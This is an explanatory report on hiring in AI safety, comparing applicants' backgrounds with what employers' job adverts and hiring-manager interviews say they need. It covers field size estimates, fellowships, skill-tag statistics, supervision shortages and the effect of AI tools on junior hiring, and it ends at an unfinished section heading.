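# AI safety applicants' backgrounds and what employers need

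## Employers, applicants and the path between them

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A small profession of researchers, engineers, policy specialists and support staff works on it at AI companies, non-profits, government institutes and universities. Here, an AI safety organisation means any employer of such people. Far more people apply to these organisations than are hired, but many of the organisations struggle to fill their posts. The usual explanation is that what applicants have learned to do doesn't match what the jobs require.

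A graduate may have an excellent degree in mathematics and have read widely about the risks of AI, but have no code to show employers and no experience training a machine-learning model (a program that learns its behaviour from data). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has advertised for a senior researcher who might spend the first three months leading a study of agent transcripts, the step-by-step records of a language model carrying out a task. At the very least, METR wants somebody who can quickly write a Python script to answer an important question from data. Comparing the graduate with a senior hire is a little harsh, but Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, describes a similar job without the word "senior" in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). That job involves building and running machine-learning experiments, and Anthropic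 looks for significant engineering experience and some part in earlier empirical research.

The applicant lacks a finished experiment that an employer can look at. Her degree is not the obstacle, since Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and tells candidates that they need no formal certificates.

She would have suited the field better in its early years. Before large language models appeared, AI safety research was mostly conceptual, consisting of mathematical and philosophical arguments about machines that nobody could yet build. Once researchers had capable models to experiment on, most of the work became empirical, answering questions by training, modifying or testing real models. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted roughly 600 technical staff, of whom only about a dozen work in groups that he labels as theoretical or as "agent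 foundations", the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers.

### The employers and their jobs

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, run their own safety teams. Anthropic's alignment team works on ways to keep models honest when they outperform the people checking them. It also deliberately builds misbehaving models to study how misbehaviour arises, and assesses new models before release. The two standard job titles are research scientist and research engineer, and Anthropic combines them into one.

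The British government's AI Security Institute explains the difference most clearly, in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026). Its research scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write up the evidence. Its research engineers build the systems that make those experiments possible and fast. The institute hires across the whole range between the two roles and asks applicants which way they lean. In *Research Engineer – Societal Impacts*, an advert for another of its teams, engineers also help to design the experiments, so a job's title doesn't reliably show how much science it involves. Pay differs more than duties do, with the institute expecting most offers to fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, while the range for the Anthropic post was $350,000 to $500,000.

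Non-profits do a wider range of work. Some are research groups much like a lab's safety team, but smaller and without their own frontier model. An older METR job advert lists such a researcher's duties as designing tasks that reveal whether a model is dangerous, checking the tasks against human performance, running them on current models, and finding out how much the results depend on how the researcher prompts and equips the model. Other non-profits do policy research or advocacy, or train newcomers. They need programme managers, operations staff and research managers. Research managers look after other people's projects and need not be outstanding researchers themselves.

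University groups are mostly small. The ones McAleese lists have between three and twenty people each, and about 130 in total. A professor typically leads the group, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the experiments. These groups routinely teach beginners, as do the non-profits that train newcomers.

The newest careful estimate of the AI safety field's size, published by McAleese in September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he counted 300 and 100. Some of the rise comes from better counting, because the new list includes more organisations. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess.

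Readers objected that the guess was low. One said that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, against the 30 in the list. Another noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total was probably 50 to 100 per cent too low as well. That inference is shakier than it looks. McAleese's new model credits each organisation with its present staff from the year of its founding, which by itself pushes the early years up. (It also means that the field has probably grown faster than the 21 per cent a year he fitted to the technical staff.)

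Estimates of the number of AI safety staff depend heavily on who is included. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff. Half a year later, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that also ran as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, put the number at 119, with 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI out of more than 11,000 employees. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai compiled those figures from public profiles and included temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs. Three of the labs still called the numbers too low but declined to supply their own. Nobody seems to have a reliable total for the field in 2026. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed published work on hiring in the field and listed such an estimate as missing information. A fair reading is that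 the field had between one and two thousand people in late 2025, excluding lab staff whose work is only partly about safety.

### What an empirical researcher does in a week

The work follows a fairly regular cycle. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that makes a good example because it fit most of the cycle into three days. To find out whether firms outside the field could do AI safety research, the researchers gave eight of them the same task in July and August 2025. The task was about unlearning, which means trying to make a trained model lose particular knowledge.

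Somebody first has to choose a question and narrow it enough to answer in a few days. Here the organisers had already decided that the project would take an existing unlearning method, make it remove the material in successive portions, and measure the result. Employers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose such questions well without constant guidance, and the AI Security Institute lists it among its requirements for scientists. It is a separate skill from those needed for the later steps, and Schons and colleagues found that even highly competent firms preferred to have an outside researcher set the direction.

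The researcher then designs the experiment by choosing a model, the data and what to compare the results with. An unlearning method that removes the target knowledge may also have damaged the model's other abilities, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which of those to measure. People with no programming experience can do much of this design work on paper.

The work also involves writing code, though rarely from scratch. The firms in the trial had to write new code around someone else's algorithm and fit the result into an existing set of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Most researchers write in Python and use a library such as PyTorch, which handles the arithmetic of training.

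The run may take minutes or days. In a training run, the computer gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers using the chosen data. In a test run, the unchanged model answers a long series of questions, and a script scores the answers. Runs sometimes crash, and a run that finishes may still produce a plausible but wrong number, because the script marked correct answers as failures or because test questions had slipped into the training data. Debugging therefore includes a lot of reading. METR's researchers go through many transcripts by hand, which is tedious but catches errors that don't show up in an average score. After these checks, the researcher repeats the run, varies the conditions, draws the graphs and writes up what happened, by which time a new question has usually come up.

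Three of the eight firms scored above 90 per cent, two earned a conditional recommendation and three earned none. Schons and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both models from mid-2025. The agents scored between 30 and 40 per cent, though newer models may perform differently. Most produced code that looked as if it worked and a coherent write-up, but few completed any unlearning run, and none completed the final evaluation the task required. Human beginners can likewise be good at the beginning and end of the cycle but have no practice in the middle, and the mathematics graduate is probably in that position.

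Employers now also want applicants who can work with AI agents. The AI Security Institute requires both scientists and engineers to be able to direct agents and verify what they produce. Agents may make the coding easier for a newcomer, but someone who has never debugged an experiment will find it hard to tell when an agent's experiment has gone wrong.

### The usual way in

Most newcomers start with a reading group, often a student-run one at a university, or with an online course from BlueDot, a training organisation. These introduce the arguments and vocabulary but give little practice in running experiments. To get that practice, some go on to ARENA, a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety work. It is free and covers travel and accommodation, but participants are expected to know Python and some university mathematics before they start.

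The next step is a fellowship, a paid research programme of a few months under a mentor. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists those open to outsiders. MATS, the largest, lasts 12 weeks and can be extended by 6 to 12 months. It pays $1,250 a week and provides another $2,000 a week for computing. LASR Labs in London puts small teams on a single project for 13 weeks and aims for a publication. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley runs for five months and accepts people with no earlier experience in AI safety. Fellows then apply for jobs, though a few move to a longer salaried residency.

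People don't have to take these steps in order, and many skip some. ARENA and the basic MATS programme together take about 17 weeks of full-time work, though completing both takes much longer in calendar time because applications open only once or twice a year. Someone who has completed every step may still have had only four months of supervised practice when she applies for a job that requires independence.

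Getting a place on a fellowship is hard. Zurek reports acceptance rates below 3 per cent at many research fellowships. Larkin cites rates of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and around 20 per cent for part-time remote ones. The two presumably describe different sets of programmes, and Zurek had not yet published the data behind her figure. She also expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such fellowships in 2026. If that is roughly right, one year's fellows will outnumber everyone in McAleese's count of the whole field. Some will have attended two programmes, and some will return to a doctorate or another career. Even so, existing organisations probably could not hire most of the rest.

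The path also suits researchers far better than anyone else. Fellowships select mainly for research skill, so a capable operations manager often has no equivalent step and depends on personal contacts. Governance has its own fellowships, roughly 15 to 20 by Zurek's count.

### Three things "mismatch" can mean

People who complain of a mismatch between applicants and jobs may mean different problems, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

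The mathematics graduate comes from the wrong discipline, at least for an empirical job. Finding out how much discipline matters in general would require following people from a given subject into the work to see which parts of the research cycle they can do and how long they take to learn the rest. Counting applicants' degrees can't show this, because a philosophy graduate may have written software for ten years and a computer scientist may never have trained a model.

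A separate complaint is that applicants have too little experience. A computer-science graduate who has completed ARENA and a fellowship has studied the right subject, but an employer may still turn him down because he has never run a project without a mentor. The relevant evidence is what employers say about supervision and what former fellows are doing two or three years later. Another course would do little for this graduate, who needs time working under someone experienced. Zurek's review suggests that experienced people are also scarce. If so, part of the shortage is that employers have too few senior staff to train junior ones.

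It is also possible that the right people rarely apply, even when there are many applications. Zurek reports that many fellowships admit fewer participants than they have room for and, anecdotally, that openings for generalists draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. But programmes may instead be turning away the people they want, since reviewers with thousands of applications spend very little time on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Applicant data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it leaves out people who never applied.

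With money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, Schons and colleagues looked for capable people outside the applicant pool. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that 403 consultancies, with over three million employees in total, have about 1,100 people with strong machine-learning research skills. The 80 per cent interval runs from about 250 to about 3,200, and a version of the same method found only nine such people out of 2,000 at Anthropic, which is absurdly low. When the team offered a two-month engagement to 97 companies, including many from outside that list, 20 applied. So there are people beyond the usual applicants who can do the work, and at least some of them will come forward when asked. A search of profiles cannot show how many would leave their present jobs for it.

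## What 3,654 job adverts asked for

Job adverts are the most direct public record of what employers want. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 adverts for work in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good.

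Staff attach one or more skill tags to each advert. Research was the most common tag, on 43 per cent of the adverts, followed by policy (24.4 per cent), software engineering (20.7 per cent) and information security (18.7 per cent), which means protecting computer systems and the data on them. The shares add up to well over 100 per cent because many adverts have two or three tags.

The adverts asked for research far more often than anything else. But "research" on this job board can mean legal analysis as easily as training a model, so its lead doesn't necessarily support the claim that employers mainly want people who can run machine-learning experiments.

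### How an advert gets onto the board

Staff at 80,000 Hours regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and outsiders. If they know the employer and the type of role, they normally spend less than a minute on the advert. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask an expert.

The people who choose the board's adverts have firm views about which work matters. In July 2026, the board's manager announced in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He thinks it quite plausible that AI will transform the world within five years. The change came too late to affect the 3,654 adverts, but the people choosing them made similar judgements about which AI jobs to list.

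80,000 Hours' staff may also have shaped the trends. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (March 2025), the organisation noted that adverts for policy skills increased after mid-2023, when it also moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. Governments were paying more attention to AI by then, so demand may well have risen, but staff may also have looked harder for policy jobs. They admit they probably find non-profit posts more easily than others.

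Some of the employers wouldn't call themselves AI safety organisations. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, says it also lists jobs where people can build useful skills, such as AI security work at a cybersecurity firm. Some of the policy and security adverts may therefore be weak evidence of what the field itself needs.

### What each kind of employer wanted

The AI companies fit the usual picture least well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek placed 645 adverts. Of these, 48.7 per cent are tagged information security, 39.2 per cent software engineering and 37.1 per cent research. Anthropic placed 253 of the adverts, but its percentages are close to the group's, so its needs alone don't explain the result.

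In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek takes the security figure as a sign of real demand and points out that very few programmes train people for this work. She adds that the need may change as AI models get better at cybersecurity. The figure is also limited because it covers only the lab vacancies that 80,000 Hours chose to list. A lab may hire hundreds of engineers for its products without any of those posts appearing on the board.

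The AI Security Institute placed 215 adverts, more than half of those from public bodies. It asked for research skills in 54.4 per cent of them, policy in 39.1 per cent and software engineering in 33 per cent. Only 11.7 per cent of other public-sector adverts had the software engineering tag. Non-profits asked for outreach, meaning communication with the public or other audiences, in 21 per cent of their adverts.

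| Employer | Adverts | Research | Policy | Research and software engineering together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | 17% |
| AI Security Institute | 215 | 54% | 39% | 21% |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 40% | 75% | 9% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 47% | 30% | 10% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% | 10% |
| All others | 1,954 | 38% | 21% | 6% |
| Total | 3,654 | 43% | 24% | 10% |

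The figures for "other public bodies" and "all others" come from subtraction, on the assumption that no advert belongs to two groups. The groups are approximate. An employer counts as a university if its name contains a word such as "university" or "college", and the list of 53 non-profits probably misses some lesser-known ones. More than half of the adverts fall outside every named group, and many of these come from small companies.

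Among 349 adverts for leadership posts, identified by words such as "head", "director" or "chief" in the title, 52.4 per cent had the management tag and only 8.6 per cent had the research tag. Staff tag only the most important skills, so the director of a research group may still need to understand research.

### What the tags cannot show

The board has no tag for machine-learning engineering. The closest substitute is adverts tagged both research and software engineering, of which there are 362, or 9.9 per cent. Adverts tagged both research and policy are slightly more common, at 11.3 per cent.

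The combination of tags is an unreliable measure of empirical machine-learning work and errs in both directions. Early in 2026, METR's advert for a senior machine-learning research engineer or scientist had both tags, as did the LASR Labs programme, which trains newcomers. A research assistant's post at the University of Bonn, on reasoning models and AI safety, had only the research tag, although that work very likely involves experiments on models. Missing software-engineering tags probably also explain the low figure for universities in the table, since doctoral students in machine learning write a lot of code.

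Counting every research advert without the policy tag gives a more generous figure of 1,157 adverts, or 32 per cent of the total. This is almost certainly too many, because it includes security researchers and social scientists. Zurek also warns, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, that writing about hiring needs often doesn't define "research", which may include legal and policy research. The share of adverts for empirical machine-learning research is probably somewhere between 10 and 32 per cent, and the tags can't narrow it further.

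The number of adverts also differs from the number of jobs. Some organisations fill posts through closed rounds that they never advertise, and senior posts are probably the most likely to be missed. An advert may also cover several hires or repeat an earlier advert for the same vacancy. Anthropic had an advert for alignment researchers open in January 2026, and a June version listed exactly the same skills with higher pay. These could count as one advert or two, and neither number would show how many people the company hired.

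### How much experience employers want

80,000 Hours also sorts adverts by experience into entry-level, junior (one to four years), mid-career (five to nine) and senior (ten or more). In its March 2025 review, it found that junior and mid-career posts made up most of the AI-related adverts of the previous two years and had grown the most. There were fewer entry-level and senior posts.

"Junior" here doesn't mean a beginner. A mathematics graduate who has never had a job is entry-level, and 80,000 Hours tells people at that stage that they will probably have to build skills and experience before aiming for most posts on the board. It also thinks its figures may understate demand for senior people, because employers often say they would love to hire someone with many years or even decades of experience but may not advertise such posts publicly.

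The board seems to have published no newer experience figures for AI jobs. Barnes gave some for biosecurity, a neighbouring field, where the board listed 287 posts in 2025. Of these, 32 were purely entry-level, 69 junior, 73 mid-career and 40 senior, and the rest covered more than one level. As in the older AI data, there were more posts in the middle of the range than at either end. Barnes used the figures to dispute the claim that biosecurity employers mostly want people with long experience.

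*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026), a more recent count published on an unsigned website, is much bleaker. It covers 69 posts open at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. The data came straight from the employers' hiring systems, which avoids the job board's selection. Only 6 per cent of the posts were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title.

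Six per cent of 69 adverts is about four, and that figure depends heavily on how the site defines an accessible post. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026), the title must contain a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or the text must state a minimum of two years' experience or less. An advert for a "Research Engineer" that gives no number of years is therefore not counted as accessible, even if the employer would consider a beginner. Only 11 of the 69 adverts gave a number, and the median was four years. The site also counts every "manager" and "lead" as senior, which the method page describes as imperfect.

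The 6 per cent is best read as the share of posts that openly invite beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot found nearly the same very small share among all the jobs on Anthropic's public board, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The 6 per cent and the 80,000 Hours data could both describe the same market accurately, because a post that requires three years' experience counts as junior on the 80,000 Hours job board and as inaccessible in the snapshot.

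### Current adverts for technical researchers

The text of an advert reveals far more than its tags about what a technical post involves. Four recent adverts make a useful comparison:

- Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), which a jobs site posted in June.
- OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, which was on the company's careers page in September 2026. The team works on making AI agents act safely.
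- The AI Security Institute's advert for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable. It has separate requirements for scientists and engineers.
- CAIS's *Senior Research Engineer*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

| Post | Main skills | Years | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, engineer or scientist | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with safety research | Depends on job level | Bachelor's or equivalent experience |
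| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | Proven strength in research engineering, machine-learning engineering, quantitative research or applied model research | None stated | None stated |
| AI Security Institute, scientist | Hands-on research with language models; experiment code; research proposals; research taste | None stated | None stated |
| AI Security Institute, engineer | Strong software engineering for machine-learning research; production-quality Python; work with language models at scale | None stated | None stated |
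| CAIS, senior engineer | Experiments on language models; tools for training and testing them; projects taken from idea to publication | At least 4 in research | Master's or doctorate in machine learning or a related field |

All four employers want people who have already done closely related technical work, but they differ more over formal qualifications. CAIS requires a postgraduate degree, Anthropic accepts equivalent experience, and the other two don't mention degrees.

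An advert that sets no minimum years of experience can still be very demanding. OpenAI wants someone who can lead a vaguely defined project and finish it. The AI Security Institute asks for a record of relevant, high-quality work, though blog posts count as well as papers. It expects to hire at the second-lowest of its five pay levels, or the one above for an exceptional candidate, so it evidently isn't looking only for people with long experience. A recent graduate could meet these requirements, but only if she had already finished some substantial projects.

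Knowledge of AI safety matters less than applicants from reading groups might expect. OpenAI says its agent safety researchers need no earlier experience in safety or alignment. But its requirements differ between teams. For a post in misalignment research, it looks for at least four years in fields such as security research or attacks on machine-learning systems, along with a strong research record.

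Some employers will take experienced programmers from outside AI safety. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, says its *Senior Research Engineer* post would suit a software engineer who wants to move into AI safety and has significant experience and fluent Python. It welcomes unconventional backgrounds for its *Research Scientist* posts, although the qualifications it suggests include a doctorate or several years of research.

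The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* role on the Societal Impacts team is open to people with experience in machine-learning engineering, data engineering or building complete web applications. All applicants must write good Python and know enough machine learning to understand recent papers. The team needs people to build the software for its studies, in which people and AI systems talk or play games together.

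An internship is at the other extreme. CAIS looks for a *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2026)* who is a current doctoral student or researcher and has co-authored at least one paper at a leading machine-learning conference. It gives heavy weight to empirical research and will overlook the degree level only for exceptional candidates with strong publications. AIS Hiring Snapshot would count the post as open to early-career applicants just because its title includes "intern", but very few new graduates would have a chance of getting it.

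### Do most employers want machine-learning researchers?

Employers hiring for technical research want people with practical machine-learning experience, though a few teams accept strong engineers of other kinds. A handful of adverts can't show how common each requirement is, but the agreement among such different employers is fairly convincing.

The claim is much weaker for the field as a whole. Even on the generous count, about two-thirds of the 3,654 adverts were for something other than empirical machine-learning research. Empirical researchers are also not necessarily the hardest people to find. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) lists the profiles that AI safety employers struggle to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field.

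Most of the jobs could still be in machine-learning research if each research advert leads to more hires than other adverts do. On the narrow count of 10 per cent, a research advert would have to lead to about nine times as many hires as the average other advert, which is hard to believe. On the generous count of 32 per cent, it would need only slightly more than twice as many, which large labs that hire continuously through a single advert could plausibly reach. The job-board data therefore doesn't rule out the claim that employers mainly want machine-learning researchers, but it gives little support for it.

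Among applicants who lack machine-learning experience, the demand for other skills mainly helps those who already have another profession, such as security engineers and experienced managers, if they know that the jobs exist. A mathematics graduate who can't yet run an experiment is no better prepared to defend a lab's computers against attack, and she isn't qualified for the senior policy posts either.

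## What hiring managers say they cannot find

A job advert doesn't show whether anyone suitable applied. In four inquiries, organisations that train newcomers or give career advice asked employers directly what they were short of. None of the four reports how many employers named each shortage.

The MATS fellowship carried out two of them. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a pseudonym) interviewed senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts in early 2024. The 31 interviews each lasted between half an hour and two hours. The interviewers promised anonymity and published a merged account, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held a given view.

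In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and most of the interviews concerned technical work. Teichman calls the findings a synthesis of impressions, so phrases like "most organisations" are fairly rough. MATS has an interest in the findings, because one is that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring, and its post about them ends by asking for donations.

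In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations trying to make artificial general intelligence go well. It published the results in a short newsletter, without a breakdown of the respondents. Barnes (2025) reposted the newsletter as *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, describing the same people as hiring managers. The head of an organisation and the manager who reads its applications may well notice different shortages.

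BlueDot Impact, the course provider, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications at organisations with fewer than 50 people. Its post about these conversations is undated and ends by recommending BlueDot's own course.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts workers into three types, and much of the later discussion of hiring uses its terms.

An iterator runs experiments quickly on an established research agenda and uses each result to choose the next experiment. The main example yams and Jones give is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of empirical projects. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in an interview with the podcaster Jacob Haimes that iterators do more than carry out other people's instructions. He says he was an iterator as a doctoral student in quantum physics, when he made and tested new hypotheses within theories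 other people had invented.

A connector creates new research agendas by linking theory to experiments. Most connectors can also design and run experiments, and they differ from iterators mainly in choosing experiments based on their own theory of the problem. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit, is one example. When Kidd asked him how he would produce more people like himself, Shlegeris suggested reading game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology.

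An amplifier knows enough about the research to follow it but is most useful managing people and projects. Kidd's example is Claire Short, a former MATS fellow who became a research manager there. He compares amplifiers to technical programme managers in software, who may not write much code but have to understand their engineers' work.

In 2024, yams and colleagues ranked what each kind of organisation wanted:

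| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to clear it. Most small organisations had formed around one connector's idea, so the founder needed help testing it and had little need for someone with a different idea. Once an organisation had around 20 staff, the founder often couldn't do all the managing alone. The row for independent research is weaker evidence, because yams and colleagues inferred it from funders who said they preferred proposals on existing research directions. Universities also wanted iterators most,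 though they valued connectors more than the labs did. The interviewers left out governance organisations for lack of data.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, objected that managers were the most important people the team was trying to hire. In reply, yams said that one manager lets a team take on five to ten iterators, so it needs fewer managers even if each one matters more. Many interviewees had apparently asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. The ranking therefore gives more weight to how many people employers want, and an employer could agree with it while finding managers much harder to hire.

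Many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become connectors. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good, and the mathematics graduate would probably have looked like one of them. Employers wanted connectors only if they had a record of good ideas. According to MATS, people develop such ideas through years of argument with others in the field. Her mathematics wouldn't have been the problem, since connectors need theory.

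### How a shortage of supervisors affects juniors

By late 2025, the employers that MATS interviewed described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Suppose a research group has two senior researchers and enough money to hire eight people. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few beginners before the quality of the work suffers. If all eight recruits needed close guidance, the senior researchers would have no time for research and the recruits would still get too little help.

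The group looks for people who need hardly any guidance. MATS found that research taste, or skill in choosing questions, was perhaps the most important thing employers lacked, and also the hardest to teach. Kidd has read a good deal about how people acquire it and found no reliable method except practice.

The group then has to work out which applicants are independent. A published paper shows that a project succeeded, but it may not show whether the applicant or her supervisor rescued it halfway through. General praise doesn't help much either, because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". The employers therefore trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a researcher whose standards they knew. They felt they had to avoid mistakes, presumably because the same few senior staff would have to deal with a bad hire.

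This selectivity probably prolongs the shortage. A junior whom nobody hires doesn't get the practice that would eventually make her a supervisor.

Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer, because a three-month fellowship project often doesn't distinguish independent researchers from those who do well under close supervision. Others preferred four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though less research would get done. MATS also suggests that mentors write structured evaluations of every fellow, covering qualities such as speed, communication and independence.

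BlueDot Impact heard much the same from its smaller group of employers, who mainly struggled to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Seniority is one sign of that independence, but BlueDot adds that a few impressive projects can count as a strong record, as can years of professional experience.

Kidd told Haimes that mentorship is still the field's main bottleneck, yet 275 people applied to mentor on a summer MATS programme, which turned down about 80 per cent of them. He thinks at least 100 good mentors miss out on a place, and he passes their names to other programmes. Mentoring a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than employing one, but the figures suggest that many researchers could find time for a beginner. Some of the shortage may therefore be in permanent posts, or in the time to manage staff year after year.

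Employers' caution is also part of the reason posts stay open. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organisation leaders and talent specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked immediately qualified, but positions still stayed open for months, and some employers openly preferred an empty post to the wrong hire. In such cases, the employer has found plausible candidates but doesn't trust its ability to choose between them.

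That distrust may be justified. Another organisation in the same interviews gave work trials to candidates with impressive operations experience and found many of them surprisingly weak, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Most of these accounts concern jobs outside research, so they don't show how often a research team turns away someone who would have managed well alone.

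A shortage of supervisors does not explain every unfilled post. Some of the larger organisations told MATS that they had enough senior staff to grow, but that internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring.

### Research and production at the labs

Frontier labs divide their safety work into two kinds of job. Researchers test whether a new safety technique works at all. Production engineers, whom MATS calls implementers, build the technique into the models that customers use.

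In the second job, a change that makes a model produce fewer harmful answers may also make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. The engineer has to improve one of these without damaging the others, inside a system that many other people are changing at the same time. Outsiders can't really practise this, because they don't have access to the labs' production systems. MATS also found that the work needs senior software engineering skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry.

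A lab that needs such an engineer already employs hundreds of people who know its code and standards. Moving one of them to safety work is easier than teaching the code to a newcomer, and the lab already knows how well that person works. In 2024, yams and colleagues reported hearing that many developers would risk "drowning" in a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Fellows therefore have a better chance at the research jobs, where a lab may value specialised knowledge, such as how to evaluate language models. It may also consider people with strong "mission alignment", the employers' term for sincere concern about risks from advanced AI. For the production jobs, MATS suggests that fellowships should have participants work together in a large shared codebase and submit changes for others to review. This would teach them to navigate unfamiliar code, though a few months of it could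 hardly replace years of experience.

Research at a lab can also demand a lot of engineering, so a mathematician who avoids production work may still have to write difficult code. The same member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that one of its best-known papers, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, would have been completely impossible without research engineers solving very hard technical problems.

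### What AI tools do to the demand for juniors

In the late-2025 interviews, some lab teams said their way of working had completely changed within three years and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features of a program. Employers said these agents helped experienced engineers much more than junior ones. Experienced engineers could see when the generated code was badly designed and explain what to change, while junior engineers often accepted it as it was, and somebody later had to rewrite the tangled code.

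If that is right, the tools take over the work that juniors used to do and make the ability to judge that work more valuable. The organisations expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They expected more demand for research taste, strategic judgement, and the ability to work with people and direct AI systems. MATS didn't measure any of this, and the comparison between seniors and juniors rests on managers' impressions.

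The most direct support from an employer comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he says that the company hires more people with extensive experience than it used to, because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher once needed a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Clark's account is stronger evidence than a forecast because it describes actual hiring, but Anthropic sells the product he credits with the change.

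The headline goes further than his remark. Marija, who took notes at a 2026 lecture by Clark and organised them with Claude's help, records that Anthropic now values two groups of hires more, one of which is apparently young people who are used to working with AI. If Anthropic really is hiring more at both ends of the experience range, the worst-placed applicants may be those with a few years of ordinary experience. A beginner who is unusually good with AI agents could still get in.

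AIS Hiring Snapshot found that a very small share of posts were openly entry-level. This fits the claim about AI tools, but the posts were counted on a single day, so the count can't show whether the share has fallen. A shortage of supervisors would produce the same figure even if AI tools had no effect. AI tools might also ease that shortage and help juniors, by answering beginners' questions and saving their supervisors some time, though MATS doesn't report that any employer had noticed this.

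Outside technical work, some employers still deliberately choose inexperienced people. An AI governance grantmaker told Zurek, for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, that it is usually a better bet to hire a young person who shares the funder's aims and give them time to learn. The grantmaker also started young and may favor the practice for that reason, but the comment shows that employers can accept inexperience when they think other qualities are scarcer.

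Most of the technical organisations interviewed in 2025 also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. The reasoning is that if AI runs more of the experiments, progress will depend more on having new directions to explore. The MATS report's author said, in answer to a reader's question, that labs still wanted iterators but expected AI to replace much of iterators' skill within a few years. Labs were already looking for people who were both connectors and iterators, or at least iterators with exceptional taste.

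There is little evidence from 2026 to test this forecast. Kidd says leading connectors and heads of labs don't need more ideas for now because they already have more than they can carry out. Haimes worried that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. He had worked with one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong but weaker at forming hypotheses and testing them rigorously. Kidd replied that a true iterator can do both. That reply rather supports the worry about how many graduates of such programmes meet his definition.

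Surveys of existing organisations are also a poor way to measure the demand for connectors. One reader of the 2024 report compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A connector with a really new idea may start an organisation, so no hiring manager would have reported a vacancy for her. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Kidd, lists founders among the main shortages. Since small organisations tend to form around a connector's idea, some of those missing founders are presumably connectors. This gives the forecast some indirect support, but founders of training programmes or security companies need quite different abilities from connectors.

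Earlier forecasts don't help much. In 2024, interviewees predicted different future needs. MATS hasn't formally checked the accuracy of its first report, although Teichman's impression is that it was right about the general direction.

### Why the 80,000 Hours list looks different

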